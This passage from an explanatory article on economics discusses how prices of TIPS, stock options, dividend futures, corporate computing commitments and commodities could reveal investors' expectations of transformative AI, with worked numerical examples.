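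This measure can cover at most the next thirty years, because that is the longest TIPS maturity, and the Federal Reserve's standard TIPS curve stops at twenty years. Investors can lock in the forward rate by buying 30-year TIPS and shorting ten-year ones, but long TIPS are much harder to trade than ordinary Treasuries or large technology stocks.

### Options and dividend futures

Option prices can help distinguish a small chance of enormous success from a large chance of modest success. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike price, so a call with a very high strike price pays only if the share price rises enormously.

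Suppose a share costs $100 today. An investor buys a three-year call with a strike of $300 and sells one with a strike of $310, for a net cost of $0.80. The pair pays $10 if the share ends above $310 and nothing if it ends below $300. At 5% interest, the cost grows to about $0.93 over three years, so the price implies roughly a 9% chance that the share will triple.

That 9% also depends on how much investors would value money if the share tripled. If investors expected everyone to be rich by then, they would pay little for the bet, and its price would understate the probability. Households that feared losing their jobs to AI might pay extra for it as insurance, which is how Chen models AI stocks. A reader of Chow and colleagues suggests another reason to pay extra. Donors who want to influence AI's development should favor AI stocks and options even at fair prices, because their money would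 be most useful if AI advanced quickly.

The main limitation of stock options is their short life. Exchange-traded options on single US stocks usually expire within about three years, and those with distant dates and very high strikes trade thinly. Their prices can show whether investors think Nvidia might triple by 2029, but not whether they expect an economic transformation in the 2040s. Banks also sell longer-dated options on long-term interest rates. These could help measure the chance of very high rates, but most cover nominal rates, so their prices reflect expectations of both growth and inflation.

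A dividend future's payoff depends on the dividends that companies in an index pay in one particular year, so we can learn something about timing from its price that we can't learn from an ordinary share price. Because the buyer pays at the end, the future's price equals the present value of that year's dividends divided by the price of a safe bond that matures at the same time.

Dividend futures are useful here because their price reflects both the present value of dividends and the price of a bond. With γ at 1, faster growth leaves the present value of the dividends unchanged but lowers the bond's price, so the price of the dividend future rises. If investors saw a 20% chance that growth would jump from 1.5% to 10% for the next decade, the price of a ten-year dividend future would rise by about 13%. Expected dividends would rise by about twice as much, so the price would still understate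 the growth investors expected.

Dividend contracts extend only about ten years and trade thinly beyond the first few. They also leave out share buybacks, and many AI companies pay small dividends or none. Andrews and Farboodi cite older research that used options and claims on dividends to infer investors' beliefs about other subjects. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have used either to estimate expectations of transformative AI.

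### Investment, land and commodities

Companies' investment spending reflects what managers expect, so it is less affected by swings in investor sentiment. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing power and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion in cash it had before listing. A company that expected demand to level off soon would be unlikely to sign such contracts.

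But a commitment of $800 billion doesn't imply an economic transformation either. Spread over ten years, it would come to $80 billion a year, a quarter of a percent of current US output. Managers may also be spending to avoid falling behind. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't get AI to improve itself. That expectation would justify heavy spending even if the industry as a whole earned little from it.

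The main estimate from 2026 comes from Wachter and Wachter's model, discussed earlier, in which the investment of five large companies implies much faster growth. The estimate has a very wide range and depends on what managers would lose if demand fell short. Spending plans reflect expectations only for as long as the leases and equipment last, which for chips is a few years. Nobody trades these plans, so an outsider who thinks the managers are wrong can't correct the signal directly.

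Chow and colleagues consider land and commodity prices poor guides to expectations of transformative AI. These prices may not depend on which AI firm wins, and if AI could replace workers but not land or copper, a boom would make land and copper scarce and valuable. But higher interest rates and the risk of extinction would lower their prices, and AI might find ways to use less of them.

### Reading both prices together

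Suppose AI stocks double relative to other stocks over a year, while the 30-year real yield rises by half a percentage point. The simplest examples, where γ is 1, show how much an investor could conclude from these changes.

The doubling suggests that investors expect AI firms to receive a larger share of the economy. In the earlier example, where AI firms start with 1% of consumption and any change comes after year 10, their expected share would have to rise to about 2.1%. That expectation could reflect a 28% chance of a 5% share or near-certainty of a 2.1% share. The doubling could also mean that buyers want more insurance against AI, that they have become too optimistic, or that other stocks have halved while AI stocks stayed the same.

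A half-point rise lowers the price of a bond with a single payment in thirty years by about 14%. If a possible boom after year 10 caused all of it, investors would have to see a 17% chance of growth jumping to 10%, assuming they saw no chance before. Combined with the 28% chance that AI firms win a larger share, this would mean that a boom accompanies about three in five of their victories. Several other explanations fit the same two numbers:

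| What changed, besides a larger expected share for AI firms | Other stocks | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| A 17% chance of a boom after year 10 | Little change | Little change |
| Certain growth of an extra half-point a year, starting now | Little change | Up half a point |
| Heavier borrowing by governments and companies | Down 8–10% | Up half a point or more |
| A 0.5% yearly risk of extinction | Down about 8% | Up half a point |

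The investor could rule out sudden, widespread confidence in a boom, unless something else was holding yields down. In the earlier example, certainty of 10% growth after year 10 raised the 30-year yield by 5.7 points. The investor could not conclude that a transformation had become unlikely, since a 17% chance of one is large.

Other prices would help narrow down the explanation. If the ten-year yield rose by 1.5 points, that would account for the entire rise in the 30-year yield and leave the distant forward rate unchanged, which would suggest the Fed or a temporary building boom was the cause. If the ten-year yield stayed the same, the forward rate would have risen by three-quarters of a point, which fits a distant boom better but is also consistent with worries about long-run deficits. A fall in other stocks would make borrowing or extinction risk a more likely explanation than growth.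 It would not distinguish borrowing from extinction risk, because both affect stocks and bonds much as greater impatience would. To tell them apart, the investor would learn more from the government's budget and companies' borrowing plans than from any other price.
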